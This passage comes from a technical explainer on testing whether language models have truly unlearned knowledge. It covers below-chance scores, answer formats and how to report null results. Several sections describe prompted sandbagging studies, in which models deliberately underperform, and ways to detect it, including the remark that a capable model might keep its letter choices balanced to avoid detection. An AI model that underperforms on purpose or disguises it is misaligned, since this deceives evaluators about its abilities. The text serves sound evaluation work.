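The "don't know" rate can't show whether the biology is gone, since a model without the knowledge ought to choose that option too. An evaluator could briefly fine-tune the model on harmless questions that always have an answer, then repeat the test. This might remove a habit of declining without teaching the model any biology. Reading the model's explanations can also help, since in one of the study's examples an RMU model chose the wrong option but named part of the right answer.

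Broken formats cause a similar problem. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found that only about 40% of an RMU model's answers consisted of a single option letter, as the test required. About 40% of those were right. They scored all the other answers at 25%, so the overall result was

$$0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.31$$

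Nearly half of this score comes from credit assumed for answers that nobody could grade. Counting those answers as wrong would have lowered the score to 16%, well below chance, even though the model wasn't avoiding right answers.

The 40% accuracy isn't strong evidence of knowledge either, because a model can get that score on these questions by always choosing the longest option. Jang and colleagues also found that scoring the letter probabilities gave similar results to scoring the written answers, so the broken format probably hid little knowledge in this case.

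### Why a very low score can reveal knowledge

A model that reliably scores below chance probably has some information about the answers, because it has to identify the right ones to avoid them so often. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss.

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The probability that a random guesser would do this badly is

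$$\sum_{i=0}^{10} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.25^i\, 0.75^{100-i} \approx 0.00014$$

or about one in 7,300. If the model deliberately answers wrongly whenever it knows the answer, and guesses otherwise, its accuracy is $(1-k) \times 0.25$, where $k$ is the share of answers it knows. An accuracy of 10% would then mean that it knows 60% of them.

The evaluator first has to rule out other explanations for a score below 25%. A model without the knowledge can score that low if the wrong options are tempting or if it tends to pick a letter that is seldom right. Shuffling the options tests for a preferred letter, and running comparable models that lack the knowledge can show whether the wrong options are unusually tempting.

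Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, doesn't usually push scores below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small open models 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects and told them to underperform. The lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. When Cacioli told them to choose the least likely option instead, their scores fell as low as 2.4%, so they could identify many right answers well enough to avoid them.

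The third model, Llama 3 8B, followed the instruction to underperform by favouring certain letters. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) reports that in a second experiment the model's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. The model chose E about half the time, even when Cacioli rotated the options so that E had different content. With the rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct option was E and 4.3% of the time when the correct option was A.

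If the right answers are spread evenly across the letters, choosing letters without regard to content moves a model's score toward chance, not below it. The score then looks like a weaker model's, but the distribution of letters can reveal that the model was choosing this way. The evidence for this is promising, but it comes from one small model that was openly told to underperform. Cacioli hasn't established how often honest models would show the same pattern under other prompts, and a more capable model might choose wrong answers while keeping its letters balanced.

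Another method is to check whether a model's right and wrong answers match the questions' difficulty, since missing easy questions while solving hard ones is suspicious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this catches models that underperform selectively but largely misses those that underperform uniformly. Uniform underperformance lowers the model's estimated ability, but an evaluator can recognize the drop only by comparing the estimate with an honest result.

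The reasoning about below-chance scores also raises doubts about whether RULE, the method from *Leak@k*, removes knowledge, even though its leakage is near zero. RULE repeatedly collects the right answers a model still gives and trains the model not to give them. With 128 answers per question, the resulting model gave at least one right answer to 4.1% of the TOFU questions, compared with 62.2% for the model that had never learned the answers. The RULE model may therefore still hold information about which answers to avoid. Its score could also be low without such information if its answers had become vaguer or less varied. An evaluator could test for the information by measuring whether the model avoids true answers more than equally plausible false ones.

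### Reporting a null result

A null result is much more informative if the evaluator runs the same test on secrets that the model is known to have memorized. Suppose this positive control shows that the test finds a share $h$ of them. If it then finds nothing in $n$ randomly chosen items, the share of items that the model has memorized is probably below

$$\frac{3}{n h}$$

If a test finds no memorized items among 300, that limits the share of memorized items to about 1% if the test never misses one, but to about 2% if it misses half. Planted canaries can serve as the positive control if the model has memorized them about as strongly as it would a real secret.

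The evaluator should report this limit with the number of items, the tries per item, the prompts and the decoding settings. They should count refusals and unreadable answers separately and give the score both with and without them. For a multiple-choice test, they should report how often the model chose each letter and the smallest amount of knowledge the test would usually detect. If the result depends on a comparison with controls, they should explain how they checked the controls for contamination, because contaminated controls can hide a real leak.

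For example, an evaluator might report that they sampled one response for each of 300 random customer records and found no matches, and that the same procedure recovered 15 of 30 planted records. In that case, the model has probably memorized fewer than about 2% of the customer records as strongly as the planted ones. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because 30 planted records give only a rough estimate of how many leaks the test misses.
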